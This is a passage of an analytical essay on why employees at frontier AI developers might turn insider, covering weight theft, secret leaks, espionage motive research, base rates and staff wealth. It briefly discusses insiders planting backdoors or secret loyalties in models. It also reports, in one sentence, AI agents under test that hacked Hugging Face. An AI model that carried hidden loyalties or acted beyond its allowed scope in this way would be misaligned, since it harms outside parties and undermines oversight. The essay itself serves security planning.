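# Money, ideology, coercion and ego as insider motives at frontier AI developers

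## What is the MICE framework, and why apply it to AI company staff?

MICE is a mnemonic from espionage for the reasons a person might betray an employer or a country: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Case officers, who recruit and run spies for an intelligence service, learned it as a guide to what might persuade a foreign official to spy for them. ASIS International's *All About MICE*, a short guide for security professionals, applies the same motives to private-company staff whom a competitor or foreign state recruits to work against their employer.

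Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now obvious targets for that kind of recruitment. Their employees can access unreleased models, the files needed to run them, and research secrets that rivals and governments want. Most of them will never use that access to cause harm. An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee, contractor or executive, who uses it to harm the organisation or the public.

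### What an insider at an AI developer could do

The most obvious thing for an insider to steal is the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a thief could also retrain it until its safety measures are gone. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats weight theft separately from other insider harms because the developer's safeguards no longer apply to a stolen copy.

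Research knowledge is harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights sit in code, documents, chat threads and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a conversation. They can be very valuable. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Two years at that pace is three halvings, so a rival who received all of that progress at once could match the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. Any real theft would be worth somewhat less, because researchers publish some of what they find and a competent rival works out some of the rest.

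An insider could also tamper with a model during training instead of stealing anything. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a secret trigger, and secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a person or group. It rates insider threats as moderately likely and raises concerns about both senior and junior staff. Executives may face unusual temptation or pressure once a model becomes capable enough to shift power, while junior engineers work directly on training data and weights with less oversight. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) relays a press account of a possible small precedent, in which an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

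An insider could also use the model as a tool. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of its models, often before release or without the safeguards in public versions. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Developers also keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters, for testing and research. An employee with access to one could get help that the public version would refuse to give, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

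The consequences can extend beyond the company. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026), an expert told CBS News that what happens inside frontier companies now clearly affects everyone outside them. An insider could try to cause a similar hack deliberately.

Finally, an employee could leak documents or plans to a journalist, a rival or the public without permission. This differs from whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger through a channel that the law protects.

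### The case for trusting staff

There is a sensible argument that none of this should cause much alarm. A public model has to be safe in the hands of hundreds of millions of strangers, most of them anonymous and some malicious. An internal model is used by staff whom the company has selected and vetted. The company knows their names, can log what they do, and can sack them, sue them or report them to the police, and they have careers to lose. If public models need heavy safeguards because a tiny share of their many users intend harm, a small, selected group should need fewer.

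The public record doesn't reliably show whether staff have earned that trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evidence on the risks of AI in general is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Theft of weights would be especially hard to see from outside, because a developer might not notice that someone had copied a file, and would have commercial reasons to keep quiet if it did.

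Thefts of research secrets sometimes reach court. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The secrets included custom hardware designs and software for training advanced models.

Distillation has also given would-be copiers an easier option than stealing weights. It means repeatedly querying someone else's model and training your own on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs no insider, but it only works on a model that outsiders can query. If a developer keeps its best model to itself, copying it requires an insider or a break-in.

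The bigger difficulty is that the argument for trusting insiders relies mostly on controlling motive. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to assess insiders' means, motive and opportunity. Means are the insider's skills and resources, plus any extra ability the internal model supplies. Opportunity is the chance to act undetected, given the access controls and monitoring in place. Authorised access gives an insider a head start on both. Hiring checks try to keep out people who have a reason to do harm, while a salary and the prospect of prosecution give the rest reasons to behave. Named logins mostly help after the fact, unless somebody reads the logs in time to step in.

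So the argument amounts to claiming that nobody with access has, or will come to have, a motive strong enough to outweigh the job, the money and the law. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people have access to a model, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them turns is about 9.5 per cent a year (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000) and about 39 per cent over five years. Almost every employee in this example stays loyal, but the developer still has a serious problem if one person can do the damage. One person may well be enough to steal weights or insights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

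Specialists do not think vetting is enough either. *AI Security Priorities* calls the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient for these threats. Delaney and colleagues accept thorough vetting and strong deterrence as evidence of safety, but say that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard it was then working to.

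Anyone who wants to test a claim about motives needs some list of what the motives might be.

### The four letters

An average CIA case officer, asked why people spy, will name the four motives in MICE (money, ideology, coercion and ego) and think of money first, according to Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

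The money motive includes wanting what money buys, such as schooling, security or a way out of debt. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who feared bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. Moscow later paid him an estimated $2.7 million.

Ideology is belief in a cause. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. Spies like Montes are more feared by counterintelligence officers, and more respected by CIA recruiters, than people who spy for money.

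The C in MICE can stand for coercion, which is a threat, or for compromise, which usually starts with the target's own mistake. An official does something illegal or shameful and comes to believe that only a foreign service can prevent the consequences. Coercion can be much cruder. In occupied France, the Germans captured Mathilde Carré, who worked for the resistance, and forced her to become a double agent.

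Ego covers vanity, the wish to matter and, in Burkett's account, the desire for revenge on an institution that has passed someone over. Some versions of the mnemonic use "excitement" instead, which Burkett thinks rarely lasts because most of a spy's life is dull. Before he approached Soviet intelligence, the FBI agent Robert Hanssen felt that the Bureau had overlooked his work and his attempts to improve it. He also collected about $1.4 million in cash and diamonds, so he could equally be classified under money. ASIS International notes that most recruits have more than one motive.

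### From "do not try to buy people" to MICE

American recruiters did not start out thinking this way. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime forerunner, was created in June 1942. Its officers worked largely in occupied countries, where they linked up with local activists and appealed to national pride. They received little training in recruitment. Two of the 50 blocks of instruction at the OSS's Advanced Training School dealt with finding and handling agents.

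Burkett reprints the list of tips that OSS recruiters worked from, and much of it resembles sales advice. Recruiters were supposed to get to know the target, fit the appeal to him (a religious argument for a priest, for example), let him make the first concrete suggestion, and leave themselves a way out in case he refused. The last tip, printed in capitals, is "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE".

In the Cold War, the CIA instead sought to recruit officials inside communist governments, who had access to state secrets and no foreign occupier to resist. The warning against buying people became much less persuasive. Recruiters learned to look for a vulnerability they could use, such as a debt, an affair or a stalled career, and MICE sums up that practice.

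Coercion has always been an awkward fit for the MICE list. CIA training discourages it because coerced agents tend to do only what will keep them out of trouble, and because they tend to be angry, which makes them dangerous to meet in a foreign city.

An AI researcher looks more like the Cold War recruitment target than the wartime one. They have a good position in a working institution, valuable access, and no immediate enemy threat. The Cold War question of what could make such a person betray their institution applies with little change.

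### Burkett's objection, and RASCLS

Burkett thinks the CIA should have retired MICE because it describes people's weak points but very little of how anyone persuades them. His best evidence is what happened after Ames walked into the embassy.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, meant to make one deal with the KGB and leave. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief in Washington, paid him $50,000 and made no threats. Cherkashin said the KGB's one concern was Ames's safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing which of its own people might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every agent the CIA had inside the Soviet Union. Money explains why Ames came, but Cherkashin got the list by persuading a frightened man that the two of them were partners.

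MICE can also mislead the officer who relies on it. If he decides that an agent is motivated by money, he may treat a committed person as hired help or cut off funds to enforce discipline. The agent may then become resentful and provide unreliable information.

Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, an acronym for six principles that make people say yes, described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini in his book *Influence*: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Burkett applies them to the stages of a recruitment, in which an officer spots a promising person, assesses and develops him, makes the pitch, handles him, and eventually passes him on to a colleague or ends the contact.

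A researcher at a frontier developer might meet a friendly consultant at a conference. The consultant sorts out a problem with the researcher's visa and asks for nothing, relying on reciprocation, the felt duty to repay a favour. He borrows authority by mentioning government contacts and a professor whom the researcher admires. Liking grows when it turns out that they share a home town and a low opinion of the researcher's manager. (Burkett wants the agent to end up feeling that the officer may be the only person who truly understands him.) The consultant offers a paid advisory role and creates scarcity by saying he needs an answer by Friday. For social proof, he casually mentions that two people from another lab already do these advisory calls.

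Commitment is the slowest to work. People like to be consistent, so a small step makes the next one in the same direction easier. Burkett's example of a first step is handing over an internal telephone directory. The researcher might first agree that science goes faster when people share, then hand over an organisation chart a week later. Burkett writes that Chinese interrogators in the Korean War got American prisoners to write that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them expand on the statement and defend it, until some airmen claimed on film to have dropped germ bombs.

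One of Cialdini's tricks is particularly well suited to extracting research secrets. When someone makes a large request and then retreats to a smaller one, the listener feels that he owes a concession in return. For example, a consultant might ask a researcher for some training code, immediately apologise and drop the subject, then ask only which of two published methods the team has given up on. The one-word answer could save a rival months of experiments.

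Much of this is convincing, though Burkett's case for RASCLS is weaker than his case against MICE. The experiments behind RASCLS come from general social psychology, and the espionage evidence is mostly retellings of old cases. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s, supposedly to support both a wife and a mistress. In Burkett's retelling, Popov also spied because his case officer reminded him of an admired older brother, helped him look competent at work, and encouraged his anger at the Soviet state's treatment of the peasants. These explanations may all be true, but the six principles are broad enough to fit most friendships, so fitting them to Popov's case after the event does little to test the theory.

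RASCLS also assumes there is a recruiter, so it can account for insiders whom an outside party seeks out and influences. It explains much less about volunteers, who act alone or offer help unasked, as Ames did when he walked into the embassy.

### What MICE is still good for

A recruiter wants to know how to move one particular person, while the head of security at an AI developer has to ask what could move any of several hundred people, most of whom no recruiter has met. A crude list of motives is useful for this, mainly because it shows which safeguards address which motive. Generous pay can weaken financial motives but does very little about ideological ones. A pre-employment check may turn up debts, but it cannot find a belief or grudge the employee forms two years later. Delaney and colleagues list, among the defences worth reporting, confidential channels for staff who think someone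 is targeting them. These channels help an employee under threat but are no use against one who is happy to cooperate.

AI security writers have their own lists of insider motives, which are less complete than MICE. *AI Integrity* names foreign intelligence recruits, ideologues and people with personal grievances, and Delaney and colleagues give much the same set. Neither list includes employees who just want money. *AI Security Priorities* includes financial pressure, ideology and foreign recruitment, but leaves out grievance. "Foreign recruitment" describes who recruited the employee rather than why the employee agreed, so it isn't really a motive. Applying MICE means specifying that reason.

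MICE also leaves out people who do harm unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who accidentally reveal information, in casual conversation or a conference presentation, among the major risks to algorithmic insights. A security team looking for motives would not find one in a researcher who lets a result slip over dinner.

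## What do past cases show about why insiders act?

MICE lists four motives but not how common each one is. The most useful public figures come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses PERSEREC's data on 209 American offenders.

### 209 American spies

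Most of the 209 people passed, or tried to pass, government secrets to a foreign state. Herbig also counts people who leaked secrets to the press, worked as undeclared agents of a foreign government, exported restricted technology or stole trade secrets. The sample includes people who were never convicted because they defected, died or received immunity before trial, as long as the evidence against them was clear.

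Coders read press reports, biographies and other published accounts of each case and recorded the motives they found. Where a person had several, the coders picked a main one, a choice Herbig admits is subjective. The table groups people by when they began spying. Its first three columns of figures give the share for whom each motive was the only or main one. The last column, calculated from Herbig's counts, gives the share of the most recent group for whom the motive played any part.

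| Motive | 1947–79 (68 people) | 1980–89 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) | Any part, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% | 33% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% | 27% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it covers both ideology and attachment to a homeland. "Disgruntlement" means resentment, usually about treatment at work.

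Money was the most common main motive in every period, but since 1990 it has been the main motive for 25 people, compared with 24 for divided loyalties. Some of the narrowing comes from the sample, because the recent group contains more leakers, foreign agents and export cases. Herbig also cites easier travel and communication, and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. But foreign birth is a poor proxy for divided loyalties, since 13 of the 30 recent offenders with some divided loyalty were born in the United States.

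Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people in Herbig's recent group, or 55 per cent. The executive summary gives money as a motive for 28 per cent of the group, but that figure is money's share of all the motives the coders recorded, 37 out of 134.

The gap between 28 and 55 per cent is so wide because mixed motives have become normal. In the earliest group, 44 of 68 people had a single motive, compared with 22 of 67 in the latest group.

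The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking about retirement, shows that motives can be hard to separate. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese contact, took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling and trips to Las Vegas. Kuo also offered him the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm in Taiwan, and Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan. A hidden camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Herbig lists money as Bergersen's first motive, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps equally, the boost to his career. Bergersen denied that money was his motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling.

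MICE has no category for what Herbig calls ingratiation, the desire to win favour with a relative, friend or handler. The closest match is the "liking" principle in RASCLS. Ingratiation partly motivated a third of recent offenders. Recognition, like ingratiation, was rarely the main motive, but it partly motivated more than a quarter of them. A security team that looked only for each person's main motive would miss both.

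Herbig could establish how 66 recent offenders got involved. Of these, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, and friends or family recruited the other 11. A defence that looked only for foreign recruiters would therefore have missed the start of about three-quarters of these cases.

The most common kind of insider is not necessarily the most harmful. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group. That is plausible, since a foreign service can tell a spy what to take and how to avoid getting caught. But Aldrich Ames volunteered and did enormous damage, and a volunteer can get a capable handler within days.

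### What spies told their interviewers

Published accounts can show that a spy was in debt, but they give much less insight into how he persuaded himself to spy. Project Slammer, a US government study, used interviews to investigate this. According to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, interviewers from eight federal agencies spoke with 45 convicted spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. They also interviewed 38 relatives, colleagues and other associates.

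The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes how the early subjects, all men and mostly volunteers, saw themselves when they started spying. A typical subject thought he was special, that he deserved better than he had, and that he had no easier way out. His options seemed to narrow until spying looked reasonable. He didn't consider himself a bad person, and he thought the crime was victimless.

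Weak security made this easier to believe. When he started working out how he might do it, he found the safeguards simple to get around and concluded that the information couldn't matter much, or somebody would have protected it better. A researcher who can copy a valuable file in an afternoon could reason the same way.

Almost all the subjects first thought of spying after they already held a position of trust. If that is typical, even a perfect check at hiring would have found no plan to spy. Some subjects later wanted to stop or considered confessing, but couldn't see how to approach the authorities without getting a long prison sentence. The report suggests giving people in this position a workable way to come forward.

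*The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017) draws on this research and similar casework to name three conditions for self-interested spying: a dysfunctional personality, an acute personal crisis, and an easy opportunity, which requires both access to secrets and a customer for them. Each can make the others worse. For example, an impulsive person gets into more financial and marital trouble than most, and that trouble then weakens their judgement. A recruiter who notices the crisis can deliberately deepen it.

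One of Wilder's cases is William Kampiles, who joined the CIA in 1977 at 22. He wanted to be a case officer, but the agency put him in its Operations Center, in a job he despised. He smuggled out a manual for the KH-11 spy satellite, hoping its disappearance would get his supervisor into trouble. After resigning under pressure, he visited relatives in Athens and gave the manual to the Soviets there, who paid him $3,000. He had a vague idea that the CIA would be impressed and use him as a double agent.

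An analyst using MICE could classify Kampiles under ego or, less plausibly, money, but neither label explains why he acted in 1978. An explanation also has to include his rejection, the end of his job, and his access to a manual he could carry out of the building.

John Walker's family gives a reason to doubt any theory that relies on motive alone. Walker recruited his brother, his son and a friend. He also tried repeatedly to recruit his daughter, who had enlisted in the Army, and offered her a great deal of money, but she always refused. His son said after being arrested that he had mainly wanted to be like his father.

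Wilder's account deliberately leaves out people who spy from conviction or self-sacrifice, so Ana Montes, who took no salary from Cuba, may not fit it well. A manager can't always see the crisis, either. Wilder's *Why Spy Now?* (2017) includes silent rage over a perceived slight alongside more obvious pressures such as bankruptcy and divorce. It also extends the three conditions to leaking and argues that the internet has made the customer much easier to find.

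### The critical path

Another approach is to examine what happened to the insider and in what order. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers (2015) describe a sequence they think recurs across espionage, leaks, sabotage and workplace violence.

An insider act starts with a predisposition the person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric or alcohol problem, difficulty getting on with people, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with an adversary. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Most people with such predispositions never harm their employer.

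A stressful event then aggravates the weakness. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee, did most of his spying during three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother had died suddenly. Trouble at work is a more typical stressor. In one study, 92 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a bad review or a quarrel, before they gave information to a foreign government.

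Under pressure, the person starts behaving in ways that colleagues notice. Shaw and Sellers call these concerning behaviours, and they range from lateness and arguments to breaches of security rules. In another set of cases involving attacks on computer systems, 80 per cent of offenders had come to their organisation's attention for such behaviour.

The organisation then responds badly. Usually it does nothing, because the relevant facts are spread across different offices or because colleagues don't want to wreck someone's career. It can also overreact. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and years later he hacked it. He said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way.

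Insiders normally make some preparations before they commit a hostile act. In a study of insider attacks in the financial sector, other people knew something specific about the plan in 31 per cent of cases.

Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified files in 2010. Manning had been bullied, had lost jobs and had long-standing links to hackers. The Army reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility, and she reacted violently to a counselling session about her performance. The Army then demoted her and planned to discharge her. It took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

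The critical path adds to MICE by giving an employer several points at which to step in, whether by easing the stress, asking about the behaviour or restricting access. Knowing whether Manning acted from ideology or ego wouldn't have helped the Army decide what to do that week. The critical path also allows for people leaving it, since a good manager or a supportive friend can change the outcome.

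The sequence has less support than the diagram suggests. The claim that events follow roughly this order rests on an unpublished analysis, and Shaw and Sellers themselves list the order as something for researchers to test. They also say that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. But *Understanding Espionage*, the original proposal for Project Slammer, cites CIA screening psychologists who had noticed that a number of spies were psychologically unremarkable compared with their peers until circumstances changed.

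In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw expands the critical pathway model to include stress from mergers, redundancies and leadership changes, and from events that affect whole communities, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. These additions are sensible, and a leadership crisis at an AI developer would certainly qualify, but they also mean that almost every employee is under some recognised stressor at one time or another. Shaw calls the model a useful heuristic and doesn't present it as definitive.

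### Problems with the evidence

All of this research depends heavily on people who got caught, which could distort the mix of motives. A spy who takes cash may buy a car he can't afford, and Herbig found reports of unexplained affluence in 21 per cent of cases. Someone who spies for a cause and takes nothing has no extra money to attract suspicion. Undercover agents posing as buyers will also tend to catch people who want to sell. Both effects would exaggerate the role of money, though nobody knows by how much.

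Wilder writes that many caught spies had been certain they were more skilled than those caught before them, in response to the idea that only incompetent spies get caught. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, started spying after Ames's arrest and thought he could do better. Confidence did not protect these spies, but their cases are not evidence about spies who are still undetected.

Motives are also hard to establish once somebody is in custody. Prosecutors have reason to emphasise greed, and defence lawyers to emphasise addiction, family pressure or good intentions. Offenders also have their pride to protect. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, called himself a soldier for freedom. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, suspects that this was partly a respectable cover for resentment about his stalled career. Penkovsky had asked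 his handlers for an American general's commission and a photograph in uniform.

Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime to explanations given after the arrest, but for some people only the later explanations exist. The Slammer proposal required subjects to have exhausted their appeals and to have immunity from further prosecution for the offence, so they had one less reason to lie. Interviews with their associates helped check their accounts.

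A more basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. MITRE, which turned the Slammer interviews into a dataset, reported that it still needed funding to collect matching data on employees presumed to be loyal. Without that data, a high percentage may mean very little. If, hypothetically, 60 per cent of ordinary employees also had a bad review or a quarrel at work over a similar period, the 92 per cent figure would make such an event only about one and a half times as common among spies. Learning that an employee had had one would raise an estimated risk of one in 10,000 to roughly one in 6,500.

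It is unclear how well findings about government spies apply to AI researchers. Many of the 1980s spies were young enlisted servicemen who wanted money. An AI researcher may have far more money, collaborators in several countries, and a nearby rival company eager to hire them. Much of what they know isn't classified, and talking about research is part of the job. Herbig's recent group is somewhat closer, since 44 per cent held no current security clearance when they began spying. Studies of employees who take intellectual property are probably a better comparison.

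I would therefore trust the list of motives more than the percentages.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Because insiders are rare, even perfect knowledge of their motives would leave a statistical problem. Two examples with invented figures show why this rarity is less reassuring than it sounds and causes more difficulty.

If each person's yearly chance of turning is again one in 10,000, independently of the others, a developer with 1,000 people who have sensitive access faces about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one insider within a year. With 5,000 such people, the chance is 39 per cent within a year and 92 per cent over five years.

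A rate of one in 10,000 may be too high. Wilder counts 20 espionage arrests in the United States in 1984 and 1985 combined, which were exceptional years, and compares them with the 1.22 million top secret clearances active in 2015. That comparison mixes decades, but it implies about one arrest a year for every 122,000 clearances. At that rate, the 5,000-person developer would have a 4 per cent chance of an insider in a year and about 19 per cent over five. However, arrest counts leave out undetected spies and most of the other ways an employee could harm an AI company.

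The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since one insider may recruit others, as happened with the Walkers. If the average risk per person stays the same, such clustering means fewer years with any insiders, but more insiders in the years that have them.

Suppose that exactly one of the 5,000 is an insider and the company has a remarkably good screening test, which catches 90 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of everyone else. The test would wrongly flag about 250 of the 4,999 innocent employees, and it would still have a 10 per cent chance of missing the insider. Each person flagged would have about a one in 280 chance of being the insider.

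Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the number of innocent people under suspicion to about five. No study described here has shown a method to be close to that accurate. Shaw and Sellers say that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is not well established, and Martin and Mercer warn that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence.

### What a motive can predict

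The test in this example raises the odds for a flagged employee from one in 5,000 to one in 280, which could justify a quiet look at access logs or an offer of help with a debt. But it can't justify treating all 250 flagged employees as suspects, which would be unfair to nearly all of them. The case of the hacked company that Shaw and Sellers describe also suggests that heavy-handed treatment can create the grievance it was supposed to detect.

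Motives are more useful for planning across a whole workforce. Past cases give a developer good reason to expect a mix of money, loyalty to a cause or country, resentment and personal attachment, and many insiders who volunteer. They also suggest watching for changes after hiring, especially when someone with valuable access is in trouble or about to leave.

Knowing the common motives does little to identify which employee will act on them, because most people want more money and many feel underappreciated at work. Herbig passes on advice from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to divide sensitive tasks between employees, so that nobody can easily misuse a system alone. If a company with 5,000 employees requires all of them to get a second person's approval before copying model weights, it doesn't have to guess which of them has a reason to steal.

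## Can money buy an employee who is already rich?

Money was the most common main motive among the American spies Herbig studied, but many of them were servicemen or officials on government pay. Staff at frontier AI developers are much richer, and some have enough money to retire. Aldrich Ames went to the Soviet embassy in 1985 for $50,000, which would mean little to these staff. A much larger sum or a better job might still tempt them.

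### What the staff own

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

Much of this wealth is in options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites the company's filing, which shows that staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The right to pay $2.91 for a share that sells for $83 is worth about $80, so the options alone were worth roughly $144 billion.

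Employees' wealth varies widely around the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and that 600 early employees have more than $100 million, while Fore says at least 400 have more than $100 million. On these figures, nearly half the staff have $10 million or less.

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That is about six times Google's average when it went public, adjusted for inflation. Salaries for many OpenAI roles start above $200,000. A venture capitalist told Fortune that a research scientist's stock grant at a well-funded start-up can be worth $2 million to $4 million.

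Employees can sometimes sell their shares before their company goes public. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in a sale the company arranged. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 account for $2.25 billion, so the other sellers averaged at most $8.3 million each. Anthropic completed its own employee share sale in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Smalera's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026).

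### Who misses out

Contractors and suppliers' staff usually own no shares in the developer, even when they work close to its secrets. A server technician could be as useful as a senior researcher to someone who wants to copy model weights, but much less useful to someone who wants to know why a training method works.

Junior employees can also have little to lose. OpenAI advertised a software engineering internship at $60 an hour. A new hire may have a large grant on paper but be unable to sell any of it, since OpenAI required people to have held their shares for two years to sell them in the October sale.

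The pay gap between AI specialists and others in the industry is growing. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, reports that the average share package for a start-up employee hired in 2025 was half as large as in 2022. Pay for AI and machine-learning engineers rose by more than 30 per cent in a year. An engineer at a small supplier may therefore work with people who earn many times as much.

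### How vesting holds people, and when it stops

Share grants rarely vest, or become the employee's own, all at once, and someone who leaves early usually loses the unvested part. The standard start-up schedule lasts four years and has a one-year "cliff", which means that nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of that year, and the rest vests in instalments.

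Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $4 million and the share price never changes.

| Time since joining | Already vested | Lost on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $4 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million |
| 24 months | $2 million | $2 million |
| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million |
| 48 months | $4 million | $0 |

If the company fires the researcher for copying files after 11 months, the researcher loses the whole $4 million grant. After four years, they would lose none of it, although they probably know far more by then that a rival would want. New grants can increase the sum at risk, as can a rising share price. If the price rose tenfold in the first two years, the unvested half of the grant would be worth $20 million.

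Competition for staff has weakened this restraint in an employee's first months. In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees must stay before receiving any shares from 12 months to six, and in December it told employees it would end the wait altogether (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly made a similar change. OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before receiving any shares. The change also lets a new employee who leaves after a few months keep some shares.

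Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 results. For someone with the average holding of $44 million, that is $4.4 million and then $15.4 million. An employee who resigns normally keeps their vested shares, even if they can't sell them yet. While they wait to sell, they still have a reason not to damage the company, but a secret theft might not affect the share price.

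Fortune (2025) reported that even former employees could take part in OpenAI's share sale if they had spent at least two years at the company.

Vesting can also give an employee who poses a security risk a reason to stay. In a separate, unproven case, an OpenAI engineer reportedly wanted to wait for shares to vest. Anyone who stays for that reason usually keeps their access while they wait.

### Does wealth protect against bribery?

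High pay should remove financial need, the most familiar reason for selling secrets. Someone with $10 million doesn't have to betray anyone to pay school fees or clear a credit card. They also have more to lose, because a conviction would end a lucrative career and a court could award damages against their savings.

A rough calculation illustrates how much wealth might raise the price of a bribe. Suppose people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that going from $1 million to $2 million feels as good as going from $40 million to $80 million. Suppose also that someone who takes a bribe has a one in five chance of getting caught, and would then lose the bribe and half of their original wealth. If we leave out prison, loyalty and guilt, the bribe must be worth at least about 19 per cent of their wealth. (If *b* is the bribe as a share of wealth, the break-even point solves 0.8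 ln(1 + *b*) + 0.2 ln(0.5) = 0.) Someone with $1 million would want about $190,000, and someone with $40 million would want about $7.6 million.

That is a big increase, but a government could easily pay $7.6 million for a leading AI model. The price also depends on how much of the person's wealth is at risk. If the person with $40 million has vested shares and expects to lose only a tenth of what they own, the break-even bribe falls to about $1.1 million.

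An employee who is rich on paper can still need money. They might borrow against their shares to buy a house and then see the share price collapse. This is conjecture about AI staff, but people with large assets can go bankrupt, and Wilder counted bankruptcy among the crises that can lead to spying.

Comparison with colleagues is probably a more common problem. An engineer with $5 million can be doing the same work as a colleague who has $100 million because she joined three years earlier. He is rich by any ordinary standard, but he may feel cheated. The typical spy in Project Slammer thought he deserved better than he had. A pay rise for everybody would not close the gap between the two engineers.

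The developer is also at a disadvantage when bidding against a buyer, who has to pay only the one employee who accepts. If Anthropic wanted each of its 5,300 employees to have another $10 million at stake, it would have to find $53 billion.

I think high pay protects against small bribes and ordinary financial trouble. It protects much less against a state or rival that wants one particular secret and can pay millions for it.

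### A bribe: Saudi Arabia and Twitter

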